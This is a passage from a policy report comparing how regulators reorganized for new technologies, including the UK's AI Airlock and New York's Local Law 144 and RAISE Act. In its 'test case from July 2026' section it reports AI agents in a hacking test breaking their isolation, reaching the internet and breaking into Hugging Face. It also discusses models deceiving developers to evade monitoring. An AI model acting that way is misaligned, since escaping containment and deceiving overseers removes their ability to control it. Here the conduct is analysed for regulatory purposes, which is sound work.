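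### The AI Airlock

The MHRA launched the AI Airlock as a pilot in April 2024 and ran a second phase from April 2025 to March 2026. It received 51 applications for the second phase, about three quarters of them from small firms, and accepted seven (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

Unlike the FCA's sandbox, the Airlock starts from an unsettled regulatory question and uses the product to study it. Some candidates take part only in simulations, workshops where developers, regulators and other experts work through invented scenarios. Others also test their product on controlled data or in the setting where clinicians would use it, without letting its output affect patient care.

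One candidate, Tortus AI, makes software that listens to medical consultations and writes them up. The company and the MHRA tried to define the point at which such a tool goes beyond taking notes and starts to influence diagnosis, because the MHRA may then need to classify it differently. Across the seven cases, the MHRA found that products built on large language models could go beyond their intended purpose without active safeguards. It also found that human review can become a weaker safeguard over time, because people may check an AI system's output less carefully once they get used to its being right.

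The Airlock cannot approve a device or change a rule. Its second phase ended with 31 recommendations to the MHRA, manufacturers and approved bodies. One was to write change control plans into law, as Congress did for the FDA in 2022. The MHRA had already said in 2024 that it intended to do this, so the sandbox added detail to an existing plan that had not yet become law.

The MHRA hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the Airlock's second phase. Participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran it, but they most consistently asked for it to produce clearer guidance. They also wanted more AI expertise within the program, and its technical experts thought six months was too short for testing. Woodnewton studied participants' experience and how the program was run, so its findings cannot show whether the Airlock has made any device safer.

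The health department has funded a third phase of the Airlock for three years from April 2026. The MHRA launched a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, and the commission's recommendations will shape the Airlock's priorities.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

A lending app that uses personal data has to satisfy both the FCA and the ICO. Both regulators pool resources with Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, according to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*. In 2024 the forum opened a pilot service, the AI and Digital Hub. A firm whose product fell under more than one member's remit could submit a single question and receive free informal advice from all of them. The forum also planned to publish case studies so that other firms could learn from the answers.

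The forum also does joint research. In 2025–26 it focused on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, and its plan for 2026–27 includes robotics and developing specialist skills across the four agencies. The forum cannot make regulatory decisions itself, so firms still need separate approval from each regulator where the law requires it.

The forum leaves out some regulators with a large stake in AI, including the MHRA and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in Great Britain. The commission has worked with the forum on a one-off project about fairness in AI. But a firm seeking the hub's advice on an AI hiring tool would probably ask first about discrimination, and the regulator best placed to answer is not one of the hub's four members.

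### One regulator or many

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three regulators in February 2026, in a hearing published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). One member, Shami Chakrabarti, compared AI to medicines, which do a great deal of good but can also do serious harm, and which no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom compared it to electricity instead, since governments mostly regulate general-purpose technologies through the sectors that use them. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the important harms arise when someone uses an AI system for a particular purpose or when a developer builds the model.

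If AI's risks arise in use, the British approach has advantages. The MHRA already knows how to define a device's purpose and collect reports when one fails. A new agency would have to learn this for every sector while competing for the same scarce specialists. Existing regulators can also start quickly. They had about three months to prepare their 2024 updates, and Ofcom investigated Grok under a law already in force. Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May 2024 the House of Commons science committee judged the sectoral approach right but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate.

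Critics object first to the gaps between regulators. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, called these gaps significant and recommended new institutions. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, told the committee that the tax authority had used AI to look for child benefit claimants who had left the country, and that 63 percent of the claimants it identified had not left permanently. She said healthcare was well regulated and social security much less so.

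Small regulators also struggle to take on the extra work. The equality commission's annual budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35 percent cut over ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future AI capacity with them before its 2025 spending review, but it never did so with the commission.

Developers of general-purpose models are harder to regulate. Ofcom regulates services, and the MHRA regulates products with a medical purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. If an update to the underlying model changes how a medical note-taker behaves, the MHRA can hold the note-taker's manufacturer responsible but has no direct power over the model's developer. The ICO can examine how developers use personal data in training, but its director of regulatory risk, William Malcolm, accepted that there were open questions about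 foundation models, the large models that other products run on.

More money and some amendments to existing laws could deal with much of the first two objections, but they would not make any sector regulator responsible for a model that thousands of products use. In its final report in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and said that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, more than three years after the government proposed its central function. The committee also found that developers had far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organizations that use their systems. It asked for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

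### The policy in late 2026

The Labour government that replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 kept their approach of leaving AI to sector regulators, but changed what it asked of those regulators. The 2024 updates concentrated on risks and capability. In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators asking how they would support safe AI adoption by businesses, as Wiggin's *ICO outlines its role in enabling AI-powered innovation* reports. The ICO (2026) published its plan in May, and Ofcom published its own in June. Both promised clearer rules and help for firms as well as protection for the public.

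The government has also proposed an AI Growth Lab. A minister told Parliament in December 2025 that it would make "targeted regulatory modifications" so that firms could try out products under safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Lab would go further than the Airlock, which leaves the rules as they are.

Legislation on the most advanced models has moved slowly. The previous government made the case for binding requirements in February 2024, according to UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. In evidence published by the UK Parliament in October 2025, a witness complained that Labour's promised AI bill was late and would probably be too narrow to cover existing systems such as ChatGPT. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson said in September 2026 that ministers should not assume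 the existing framework would always be sufficient. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

In October 2026 the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers would cover much of what the sector regulators cannot reach, and the government itself would hold them. The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, already tests advanced models.

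A dedicated AI law is still some way off. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on December 2 that the government wants international agreement on safeguards first and will seek it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

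## New York's use of existing agencies to enforce AI laws

New York has passed binding AI laws and assigned them to existing agencies, whereas Britain asked its regulators to apply principles that had no legal force. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use in hiring, since July 2023. Under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) will start overseeing frontier developers on January 1, 2027. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

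### What Local Law 144 asks of employers

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the 2021 law as the first of its kind in the nation. The law covers software that scores candidates for a job or promotion, but only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment.

Employers that use an AI hiring tool covered by New York City's law must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they will use the tool and that candidates can ask for an alternative (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

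The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a low one can still comply.

None of these duties requires an employer to tell the city that it uses such a tool. The department can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but only if it learns of the violation. A shopper who is overcharged often notices and complains, but a rejected applicant who received no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

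### The Comptroller's audit

In a review published in December 2025, the State Comptroller, whose staff audit state and city agencies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

Timko and Schmidt describe the audit's methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors interviewed staff at the department, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, and the city's Commission on Human Rights. They reviewed the department's procedures and its data on inquiries. They tested the system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools, and they repeated the department's check of 32 companies.

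Three quarters of the test calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools. The online instructions did not explain how to file this kind of complaint either. According to Recording Law's *New York AI Laws and Regulation* (2026), a legal information page, the department received two complaints in those two years. The department had done little to publicize the law and had not looked into why so few people complained.

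The check of the 32 companies is the best evidence on the quality of the department's own work. The department took the companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had posted bias audits. It found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. A full investigation might not confirm all 17, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences of judgment. The sample also favored compliant companies, since it could not include any that ignored the law and posted nothing.

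The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews and could ask the Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but it used neither when it decided whether the companies had complied. Some SEC staff had trouble reaching busy experts, whereas New York City's reviewers had experts available but were able to close cases without consulting them.

The department could also have opened cases without waiting for complaints, but it rarely did. It did not routinely track whether companies renewed their bias audits each year or follow up on leads from federal discrimination cases. In the few cases where it acted, it did not check whether the company had fixed the problem.

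### The department's reply

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first argument is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. Its evidence was a handful of complaints that got through a faulty system and a review that missed most of what the auditors found.

The argument about limited resources is stronger, because checking a bias audit takes statistical skill and the city has many employers. But limited resources do not explain why the department did not use its own workbook or the city's technologists.

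According to Timko and Schmidt, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to write clearer instructions, train staff across its divisions, and track each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also promised to consult the Office of Technology and Innovation, monitor the annual audits, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It would not commit to studying why complaints were so rare, searching for unreported violations, or investigating all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

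The department is repairing the complaint system but still depends on it. The repairs will help applicants who know that a tool assessed them, but not those whose employer never told them. DLA Piper, which advises employers, expects stricter enforcement. The city council has since passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

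### The RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul thought the original placed broad duties on developers without being specific enough. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version borrows heavily from California's frontier AI law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

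The act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An equally capable model trained with computing below that 10^26 threshold falls outside the act.

A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The act gives the new office at DFS these main tasks:

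- **Registration.** Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the official text of that section, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The developer renews it every two years, and the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.
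- **Incident reports.** All frontier developers, large or not, have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- **Internal use.** Large developers normally send a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. This matters because the public cannot observe such models at all.
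- **Rules.** The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to write regulations to implement the act and to consider further reporting requirements, such as information on what happened after an incident.
- **Fees.** DFS divides the full cost of administering the act among the large developers.

The department's power to write rules is broader than its power to punish, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls both broad. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, which cover failures to report, misleading statements about risk, and breaches of a developer's own framework. These penalties can reach $1 million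 for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private parties no right to sue.

The act also does not let the office approve a model before release, inspect it or order a developer to withdraw it. The office registers companies and collects information. Companies must register to do business, but the office does not judge whether a model is safe when it registers them.

| Power | Who holds it | Position in early December 2026 |
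|---|---|---|
| Register large developers and publish a list | The DFS office | Registration opened in November; companies must file by January 1 |
| Receive and review incident reports | The DFS office | Duty to report starts January 1 |
| Write rules | The DFS office | Power starts January 1 |
| Charge developers for the cost of oversight | DFS | Power starts January 1 |
| Fine companies over registration | The DFS office, after a hearing | Power starts January 1 |
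| Sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | The attorney general | Power starts January 1; a new unit is hiring |
| Report to the governor and legislature | The DFS office | First report due from January 2028 |

### Why a financial regulator

DFS oversees banks and insurers, which makes it an unusual choice for AI safety. California's law sends incident reports to the state's emergency services office instead. New York probably chose DFS for administrative reasons, since it already registers companies, handles confidential filings, writes detailed rules and charges the industries it oversees for the cost. Adrienne Harris, its superintendent until 2025, said in budget testimony that it regulates about 3,000 firms, including banks, insurers and virtual currency firms. Insurance Business' *New York State Department of Financial Services* lists a cybersecurity division at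 DFS and a research and innovation division that supervises crypto and fintech.

Other states' financial regulators could also help the New York State Department of Financial Services. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The department's leadership has some relevant experience. The official who testified for the department at a 2026 legislative hearing had worked on AI, data governance and fintech risks at the Federal Reserve. But the department still has to hire people who know how a frontier model might evade its developer's controls.

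New York's closest precedent is virtual currency. In 2015 DFS began requiring crypto businesses to hold a special license, the BitLicense, two years before the SEC set out its position on crypto. The state therefore had clear rules early, but it licensed firms slowly. Circle received the first license in September 2015, Ripple's subsidiary the second in June 2016 and Coinbase the third in January 2017, although a few firms obtained trust charters instead. Weak applications can also slow licensing, so these dates alone do not show that DFS was understaffed. But Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in March 2025 Harris described the previous three years as a period of investment in staff, technology and simpler procedures. That investment covered the whole department and began about seven years after DFS introduced the license.

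The RAISE Act should avoid a similar queue, because the office does not have to judge a company's safety before accepting its registration. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that could change this by requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors. The proposal might also limit the computing power available to AI companies. Licensing auditors and reviewing their work would require the kind of case-by-case judgment that took DFS a long time with crypto, so the office would need experts in place before those duties began.

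### The office's first steps

The RAISE Act requires an office within DFS but does not name it. In early 2026, Hochul announced the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. According to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), DIGIT was meant to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws in general, a much broader job than administering the RAISE Act.

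*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul named DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21. The hire came late, nine months after Hochul signed the original act and just over three months before it takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits an office whose first job is to collect and check filings, but critically reading a developer's assessment of its models' risks will also take people who have built or tested such models.

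DFS announced that DIGIT had opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office met its first practical deadline about seven weeks early.

DIGIT's funding looks more secure than that of most state AI offices. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a survey by the National Association of Chief Information Officers that found 56 percent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent considered a lack of staff a major challenge. The respondents mostly manage their own governments' use of AI, so the comparison is loose. Fees give DIGIT dedicated funding, but they will come from a small group of very large companies with a strong reason to question its spending.

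### The attorney general's unit

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) says the unit will be in the Economic Justice Division, work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, and share its expertise with other parts of the office. It is therefore a specialist unit whose members will also serve as embedded experts. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the same division, will lead it. EconoTimes reported that hiring was under way.

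The unit will also enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. Its wider interests include privacy, scams and cybersecurity. All these areas will probably produce far more cases than the RAISE Act, which covers only a few companies, so the unit may spend little time on frontier developers unless James reserves staff for them. The SEC replaced its crypto unit with one that had a similarly wide list of duties.

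The act gives enforcement powers to the attorney general without mentioning the unit, so a later attorney general could close the unit by internal order. Closing the DFS office would take a new law. Both could lose their role under the act if a federal court struck it down. Spangler notes that a December 2025 executive order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The weakest point in the design may be the handover of incident reports from DIGIT, which will receive them, to the attorney general, who will decide whether to sue. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), DIGIT only has to consider forwarding a report "as appropriate". The attorney general's lawyers could lack the document a case depends on unless the two offices agree on a routine for sharing reports.

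Members of the public can also send reports to DIGIT, but the office is required to review only those from developers. The attorney general has a separate portal for technology workers to report dangerous AI development. A worried engineer has to choose between the two offices, and Local Law 144 shows that a complaint can easily get lost when agencies have not settled who should receive it.

### A test case from July 2026

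In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased internal model. As Narayan describes, the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose the same thing happened in New York in January 2027, with a model above the computing threshold.

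The developer would first have to decide whether the event was a critical safety incident. The act defines four kinds. Two of them, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), count only if someone dies or is injured. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in that hurt nobody and caused less damage than that would fit none of these.

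That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exclusion might not cover an evaluation of hacking skill, which is not a test of deception. But the developer's lawyers could argue that using an overlooked channel is not deception, or that the risk had not risen enough. The developer would first decide whether to report the event, and if it chose not to, DIGIT might learn of it only from a quarterly summary or a whistleblower. DIGIT could reduce the uncertainty by using its rulemaking power to require reports of less serious incidents.

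If the company did report, it would have to give the date, a short description, why it considered the event a critical incident, and whether the model was in internal use. DIGIT would review the report and decide whether to pass it to the attorney general. The report would be exempt from the state's public records law, so the public would first read about the incident in DIGIT's annual report, first due in January 2028, which can describe incidents only in anonymous and aggregated form.

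## What separated effective reorganizations from ineffective ones

The regulators in the eight cases built units ranging from an advisory office of eight people to a licensing division of several hundred. The first table compares their choices, and the second gives the results on the four tests of effective adaptation. "No evidence" means no usable measure is available.

| Case | Form | Decision rights | Specialist staff | Legal powers |
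|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, crypto assets | Specialist unit in enforcement; innovation office (FinHub) | The unit investigated and recommended charges; FinHub only advised | About 116 across the agency in 2023, six of them at FinHub | Existing securities law |
| FDA, digital health | Advisory center inside the device center | None; the ordinary review offices decide | No evidence | Existing device law, plus a 2022 provision on planned software changes |
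| FAA, drones | Three program offices in turn | None; the operating divisions approve or refuse | No evidence since 2014, when the office wanted 20 more positions | Existing aviation law, plus acts in 2012 and 2024 that set tasks and deadlines |
| US bank and consumer-finance regulators | Innovation offices at four of five agencies | None | Eight each at the CFPB and OCC in 2023 | Existing banking and consumer law |
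| FCA, fintech | Innovation division with an advice service and a sandbox | Staff choose who enters and oversee the tests; firms still need authorization | No evidence | Existing financial law |
| NRC, new reactors | New division, 2007–2019; a similar one since 2026 | Power to review applications and sign licenses | About 253 at the start, 469 in 2011 | Existing nuclear law, mainly the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
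| UK regulators, AI | Small central team in a ministry; specialists at some regulators | Each regulator keeps its own | About 60 AI experts at Ofcom and three at the MHRA in 2024 | Existing sector laws; the AI principles do not bind |
| New York, AI | City: an extra duty for an existing department. State: a new office at DFS and a unit under the attorney general | City: can seek penalties. State: DFS registers firms and writes rules; the attorney general sues | City: no evidence. State: first full-time hire at DFS in September 2026 | New laws for both |

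| Case | Competent, timely decisions | Serious harms | Expertise | Survival past a change of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | In dispute | Over 130 cases by 2023; no evidence on the share of fraud caught | Strong in 2023; no evidence on how many specialists remain | No: FinHub closed and the unit shrank |
| FDA | Record output in 2025; no evidence yet on its quality | Recalls of 6.3 percent of AI devices by late 2024, many of them early | Weaker since the departures of 2025 | Yes, so far |
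| FAA | Weak: conflicting answers and missed deadlines | Few accidents, for unclear reasons | Short of staff in 2014; no later evidence | The role lasted, under a series of offices |
| Bank regulators | No evidence | Weak: nobody caught the Synapse shortfall in time | No agency measured it | OCC yes; CFPB in doubt; NCUA unclear |
| FCA | Faster authorization for the firms it helped | No evidence for sandbox firms | No evidence | Yes, in operation since 2014 |
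| NRC | Slow for years; one evaluation finished early in 2025 | No evidence, because few new reactors exist | Weak: a fall of more than half in licensing staff, 2016–2021 | No: the office merged for lack of work |
| UK regulators | Uneven | Gaps around general-purpose models | Strong at Ofcom, thin at the MHRA in 2024 | Yes: the policy outlasted the 2024 change of government |
| New York | City: weak. State: too early | City: no evidence. State: too early | City: experts available but unused. State: too early | Too early |

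Preventing harm is the main reason to have a regulator, but the column on serious harms has the least evidence. Most of the comparisons below therefore concern decisions, expertise and survival.

### Decision rights and required work

Giving an office power of its own did not ensure that it would last or do its job well. The NRC's Office of New Reactors could sign licenses and lasted about 12 years, while the OCC's innovation office, which can only advise, has been open in one form or another since 2016. New York City's consumer department could seek penalties from employers, but it missed most of the violations that state auditors found at the same 32 companies.

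Required work is a better predictor of whether an office lasts. Offices that received files whether or not the leadership cared about the subject tended to last. In 2025 the SEC closed FinHub but kept the office that reviews crypto companies' filings. That same year, the FDA's review offices authorized a record number of AI devices while its digital health center lost its leaders. The NRC merged its Office of New Reactors after most of the office's applications disappeared, which also fits the pattern. The OCC's office is a counterexample, since it has lasted even though nobody has to consult it. But it costs little to keep, and it paused its outreach events in 2023, so an office can stay on the organization chart without doing much.

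An agency head can also take back decision rights at any time. In *Subdelegating Powers* (2017), Jennifer Nou argues that lower-level officials and career staff hold much of an agency's real power because the head has passed it down to them. One of Nou's main examples is the SEC's enforcement director. In 2025, the commissioners withdrew the director's power to open formal investigations. An innovation office with delegated authority would have had more influence than FinHub, but probably not much more security.

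### Contact with the people who decide

Experts seem to have improved decisions when the ordinary procedure involved them in each case. The FCA could move firms from its innovation service into a specialized authorization route, and those firms got quicker answers. At the FDA, the reviewers who judge a device also review its change control plan. In the agency's Pre-Cert pilot, however, some staff visited the companies and others judged the products, and the reviewers struggled to use their colleagues' summaries. The FAA's central drone offices could call meetings but could not settle disagreements between divisions, and companies kept receiving conflicting answers.

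Routine contact between experts and decision-makers is the best-supported predictor of good decisions. A formal channel for that contact is not enough, since New York City's reviewers had one and did not use it. None of the eight cases clearly contradicts this finding, though the SEC's enforcement unit comes closest. Its specialists worked on crypto cases themselves, but the quality of their legal judgment remains in dispute because the agency dropped its largest cases before a final ruling.

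Contact with decision-makers did not guarantee that an arrangement would last. The Federal Reserve's Novel Activities Supervision Program worked directly with bank examiners, but the Fed announced after two years that it was ending the program.

### New legal powers

New legislation helped where an old statute blocked something specific. The FDA could not make Pre-Cert work under its existing authority, and Congress then wrote change control plans into law. Elsewhere, new laws achieved less. New York City barely enforced Local Law 144, and the FAA missed most of the deadlines Congress set for its drone work. The FCA ran its sandbox largely by attaching limits to ordinary licenses.

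New powers therefore do not generally predict good decisions. They are more useful for protecting an office from closure. The SEC needed only Congress's approval of a budget transfer to close FinHub, whereas New York would have to pass a law to abolish the AI office at DFS.

### Concentrated or scattered experts

The FDA's 2025 layoffs are a useful test of whether scattering experts protects them, because the cuts hit the whole device center. Citeline's *Weekend US FDA Layoffs Cost Device Center Many AI And Digital Health Staffers* reports that the center lost more people than any other part of the agency in the first round. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff* quotes an estimate from the head of AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, that at least 180 of the center's roughly 2,000 employees lost their jobs. Industry fees paid for many of those posts,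 but this dedicated funding did not protect them and may have made the center more exposed. The AdvaMed head thought the cuts fell heavily there partly because the fee agreements had required the FDA to add staff.

The agency tried to rehire some of these people, but a year later MedTech Dive described the device center's regulators as overworked and understaffed. Specialists in the review offices and the digital health center all worked for the agency and faced the same cuts.

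The SEC deliberately dispersed some of its crypto experts. Davis Polk's *SEC Repurposes Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit* reports that some members of the crypto unit returned to general enforcement work when the unit shrank. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Replaces Crypto Enforcement Team with Smaller ‘Cyber’ Unit* (2025) reports that Laura D'Allaird, a co-chief of the old unit, would lead the new one. The SEC therefore kept more of its crypto knowledge than the drop from 50 people to 30 suggests. But lawyers who return to general enforcement get little practice with crypto, and colleagues may not know to consult them.

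Neither concentrating experts in one unit nor spreading them across the agency has a clear advantage in keeping them. Having enough experts probably matters more. Ofcom had about 60 AI experts in 2024 and roughly as many two years later, while the MHRA had about three people working on AI devices, too few for their arrangement to make much difference. Even a large staff can shrink, as the NRC's staff for new reactors did, falling by more than half once the work declined.

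### Goals and plans

Written goals did not predict which offices would last, although auditors put great weight on them. FinHub adopted written goals in July 2024 and closed the following year, while the OCC's office had none in 2023 and is still open.

GAO also rated the five bank and consumer-finance regulators on five practices of good workforce planning, such as identifying critical skills and monitoring progress. The OCC was the only agency that did not monitor its progress at all, yet it has the most durable innovation office. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had the best ratings, but the Federal Reserve later ended its special supervision program, and the FDIC had already stopped using its innovation office to talk to industry.

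These contrasts are about survival, and good planning might still improve decisions. That can't be checked, because none of the five agencies had measured whether its fintech training improved its staff's skills. Choosing goals that are easy to count can also lead staff to concentrate on what they can measure, at the expense of the agency's real purpose. Carrigan and Poole (2015) call this goal displacement in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how regulators' design affects their work. FinHub's 2024 goals carried this risk.

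### Leaders who want the office

The clearest changes followed new leaders. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 56 SEC actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). The agency started 52 of them while Gensler was chairman and four in the rest of the year, a record low.

The decline in enforcement began earlier, though. A review on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance lists 501 stand-alone actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023, 431 in 2024 and 313 in 2025. The first drop, of 14 percent, came under Gensler, so the change of leadership and the staff losses can explain only the second drop, of 27 percent.

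A cleaner example comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against job discrimination. Carrigan and Poole describe a study by Wood and Waterman (1991) of the agency after President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who favored industry, as its general counsel in 1981. The number of lawsuits the agency filed fell almost at once, although its staff had a very different outlook from Connolly's, and rose just as abruptly when he left. This reversal makes it much harder to attribute the change to a long-term trend.

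New leaders can also increase an agency's output. The SEC lost hundreds of enforcement employees over two years, according to Law360, but still wrote a major crypto proposal. Randall (2026) reports in *Atkins* that the August 2026 proposal included two exemptions from registration for crypto issuers and a safe harbor under which some assets would not count as securities. Industry had sought clear terms like these for years, but it is uncertain whether they will protect investors.

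Some reorganizations survive a change of leadership. Britain's Labour government kept its predecessor's policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, and the FAA has had a central drone office under every president since 2006. UNSGSA and CCAF's *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019) lists executive support among the conditions for an effective innovation office, along with coordination between agencies and technically capable staff. The report is based on interviews with over 40 regulatory authorities and other experts. Many of the interviewees ran the schemes they were discussing, so they were in a good position to know what had helped but had reason to judge the results generously.

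An arrangement nearly always survives if the next leaders agree with its purpose, but that is almost self-evident and gives an agency little to act on. Current leaders can control how hard their work is to undo. Undoing an internal order is easy, but undoing a statute, a finished rule or an office that has to process applications is much harder.

### Timing and shocks

Starting early did not help much. New York's financial regulator licensed crypto firms before the SEC had settled its position, but it took 16 months to issue its first three licenses. The FAA opened its first drone office ten years before it issued a rule for small drones.

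Poor timing is mainly a problem for large divisions. The NRC hired and trained hundreds of people for reactors that companies never built, then spent a decade shrinking. A small innovation office that misjudges demand wastes only a few salaries. The FCA started with a small team, added the sandbox two years later and made the whole project permanent a year after that, so its commitment grew with the number of firms that applied. This is the best model among the eight for an agency that cannot predict demand, although it suits advice better than licensing, because a small team cannot review even one reactor.

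Agencies acted after disasters, usually to address the failure that had just happened. The FDIC proposed better records for pooled accounts five months after Synapse went bankrupt. After Fukushima, the NRC moved staff to safety improvements at existing plants. But the FDA's change control plans and the FCA's sandbox did not follow a comparable disaster in their fields, so an agency can adapt well without one.

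Reform after a disaster can also rest on an untested theory of what went wrong. Carrigan (2012), in the doctoral dissertation *Structured to Fail?*, notes that policymakers overhauled the responsible regulators after the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima accident, each time assuming that the regulator had failed because it also had other jobs.

### Four theories of reorganization

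James March and Johan Olsen, the best-known skeptics of reorganization, studied twelve twentieth-century attempts to reorganize American government comprehensively in *Organizing Political Life* (1983). They found no major effect on costs, efficiency or control. They argue that the short-term result of a reorganization depends heavily on what busy politicians happen to be paying attention to. They also argue that the announcements and ceremonies matter in themselves, because they express a belief that deliberate action can improve government.

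This account fits the FAA's history fairly well. The agency has announced a new central office for drones three times, and none of those offices had the power to approve a flight. The account fits the NRC's history badly, because the NRC's 2006 split moved hundreds of people and the authority to sign licenses. March and Olsen also point out that comprehensive reorganizations are a small fraction of all administrative changes, so their finding gives much more reason to doubt a comprehensive reorganization than a single new unit.

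Nou is more optimistic. *Intra-Agency Coordination* argues that agency heads use their discretion over structure to get information, because they cannot read every file and each layer of staff passes up conclusions instead of raw data. When conditions outside the agency become more uncertain, Nou expects heads to create structures that bring them specialist knowledge more efficiently. The SEC's decision to make FinHub a stand-alone office fits this prediction, but the CFPB faced similar technology and moved its innovation office further from the director. Nou's theory could explain this by differences in leaders' preferences, but it then predicts much less.

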